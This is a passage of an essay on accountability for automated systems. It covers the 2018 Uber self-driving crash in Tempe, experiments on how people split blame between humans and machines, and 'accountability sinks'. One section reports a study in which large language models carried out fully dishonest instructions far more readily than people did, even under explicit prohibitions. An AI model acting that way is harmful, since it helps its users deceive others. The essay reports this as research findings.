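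Uber had set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but even a much weaker performance might have saved her.

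Vasquez had real control too. A television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction near the time of the crash. She had a clear line of sight to Herzberg for the last 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

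But the NTSB also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and found that Uber had done too little about that risk. In autumn 2017 the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings. The few times they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

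Managers also had reason to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Operators were used to encountering such pedestrians, and Uber's training course included dummies that crossed this way. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its software, as revised after the crash, would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it suggests that the company was able to correct the fault.

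The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, but prosecutors had to decide whether to charge anyone.

The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so the case went to a neighbouring county. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019) reported that the same letter recommended returning Vasquez's case to the police for further investigation. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence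 of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, 2023).

| Party | What it could have changed | What it bore |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Whether she watched the road | The loss of her job, more than five years of legal jeopardy, a conviction and probation |
| Uber | The software, the disabled brakes, the number of operators and the checks on them | A nine-month halt to testing on public roads, the end of its tests in Arizona, and a settlement with Herzberg's family |
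| Individual managers and engineers at Uber | The particular decisions behind each of those | No criminal charges |
| Arizona | Whether companies needed approval to test | Criticism and two recommendations from the NTSB |

The record supports part of Elish's argument. Vasquez was at fault, but the distribution of blame looks wrong, because she was the only person to face a criminal court although the company controlled far more of the conditions. It is probably much easier to prove that a driver was watching a screen than that a staffing decision caused a death. The prosecutor also cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about the company's safety culture.

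Accountability worked better here as an incentive than as a way to assign blame. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It made these changes without a conviction, under pressure from investigators, the press and a governor who had suspended its tests, although that pressure came only after a death.

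### How people divide the blame

Experiments can hold the facts constant and change only who made the mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described fatal crashes in cars with two drivers, a main one and a second who could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more than the other, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

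The driver and the car both made mistakes in Tempe, so the finding suggests that the public would have blamed the car too little. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers, and recommended national safety rules instead. Their fear looks too pessimistic after the Benavides case, where the jury punished Tesla even though jurors held the driver more responsible.

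A machine can increase the blame on the doctor who uses it. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked people to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI system had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient. When the system had spotted it and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% did. The figures for the cancer were 64% and 79%. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they knew how often the system was wrong.

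Blaming a doctor more for ignoring a correct warning is reasonable. But a doctor who expects this has a reason to follow warnings she doubts, like the reviewer in the earlier example, who finds it safer to confirm a refusal than to override it. Her fear of blame then weakens the independent judgement she was there to provide.

In other studies, people readily blamed the machine. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) reviewed experiments in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Another experiment found similar results for systems described as autonomous. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found that people blamed an AI system more when it seemed to have a humanlike mind, and sometimes blamed the company behind it less.

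These results concern parties at different distances from the machine, so they conflict less than they seem to. Vasquez and the radiologist were beside it, where people could easily picture them acting differently. The company in Joo's study was further away. The evidence is consistent with people blaming operators too much and organisations too little, though no experiment here tested that pattern directly. Most of the experiments also lack an agreed measure of how much blame each party deserved, so they can show that blame shifts but not always that it is misplaced.

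Lima and colleagues also worry that software that explains its decisions may attract blame that belongs to its developer, or shift blame to the people it makes decisions about. If the benefits software tells the claimant that two more payslips would have changed the result, the refusal starts to look like her own fault, even though nobody had asked her for them. Lima and colleagues argue for this but haven't shown it experimentally, and the delivery-robot study that Danaher cited suggests the opposite.

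### Asking a machine to cheat

In the cases so far, blame failed to reach the people who had control because of mistakes or missing evidence. People can also deliberately keep blame from reaching them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how people behave when a machine can lie for them. Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine, in various ways, to report for them.

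| How participants gave instructions | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| No machine: they reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for what to report after each roll | About 75% |
| They chose the data that would train the machine | About half |
| They set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit | 12% to 16% |

To cheat with a rule, a participant had to write something like "if the die shows 2, report 6", but with a goal she only had to turn a dial towards profit and let the machine work out the rest. People therefore cheated more when they could avoid spelling out what they wanted. An agency's executive could similarly ask for software that "reduces spending on doubtful claims" without telling anyone to refuse people who qualify.

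The participants in the experiments seem to have been protecting their own view of themselves. Nobody was going to punish them, so the experiments don't show people escaping blame from others. Real managers also have to consider courts and newspapers, which could make them more honest or give them another reason to keep their instructions vague.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either other people or large language models to carry out. Participants did not consistently ask the models to cheat more often than they asked people, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The result supports the earlier worry about an insurer that replaces its doctors with software, though newer models may refuse more often.

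### Accountability sinks

An organisation can lose track of who is responsible without anyone meaning to cheat. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that leaves nobody able to answer for a decision. In one of his examples, from 1999, the airline KLM put 440 squirrels through a shredder at Amsterdam's airport because they had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following instructions, and the airline was following a government order. Nobody involved seems to have had both the authority to make an exception and a reason to think of one.

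Davies holds that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. An accountability sink breaks that connection by letting a rule or a computer make the decision, while the public deals with an employee who can't change it. A passenger who loses her seat can shout at the gate agent, but her complaint never reaches whoever decided to overbook the flight.

An accountability sink and a moral crumple zone can exist in the same office. The reviewer takes the blame for the refusal, but nobody can tell the claimant who can change the rule for irregular wages. Dismissing the reviewer would make the sink harder to notice, because the agency would appear to have held someone accountable.

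### Would anyone accept the blame without the control?

Supporters of naming a responsible human can reasonably reply that if the law makes one person answer for the software, a sensible candidate will refuse the job unless it comes with enough control to do it properly. To fill the job, the agency would have to grant that control before anything went wrong, so nobody would be left in the crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

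Uber's experience counts against this. It employed 254 vehicle operators in Tempe, none of whom controlled the software or the staffing. People take such jobs because they need the money, think an accident unlikely or trust themselves to stay alert. A worker who refuses may lose the job to someone who accepts it.

An employer can also pay people to accept the risk of blame. Suppose a reviewer has a 1% chance each year of taking the blame for an error, which would cost her 30,000. The expected cost is 300 a year, so she may accept the risk for a raise of 400. Giving her twenty minutes a file instead of six would mean hiring more than two extra reviewers to review the same eighty files a day. An agency that looks only at its own budget will pay the 400 and keep the quota.

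The argument is stronger for senior people. An executive with other offers can afford to refuse, and a penalty such as prison or the loss of a licence is hard to offset with a higher salary. He can also read a contract and see what powers it leaves out. Even so, his acceptance proves only that he found the terms attractive. To count as evidence of control, the role would have to include four things:

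- The power to stop the system. Vasquez could stop one car, but she could not ground the fleet or switch Volvo's brakes back on. The executive would need to be able to suspend the software for a whole class of claims without asking anyone's permission.
- Time. A person who has to step in within a second has very little control, however clear the rules are. The executive needs hours set aside for the task, and reviewers need enough time to read a file.
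- Information. Vasquez's screen did not tell her that the software kept changing its mind about what was ahead. The executive should see error rates by type of claimant, overturned refusals and reviewers' complaints, before his managers have summarised them.
- Protection for using these powers. If he pauses the software for a week and the fault turns out to be minor, the delay will annoy his superiors. He needs to know that they can't dismiss him or cut his pay for a pause that was reasonable on the evidence he had.

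An outsider can check most of this by asking when the executive last used his power to stop the system, what happened to him afterwards, and how quickly a test order suspends the software. If he has never used that power, it may be only because nothing has gone wrong, so the test order is better evidence.

The law would also have to prohibit the agency from running the software while the post is vacant. A candidate who found the job's powers inadequate could then keep the system off by turning the job down, as long as every other competent candidate did the same.
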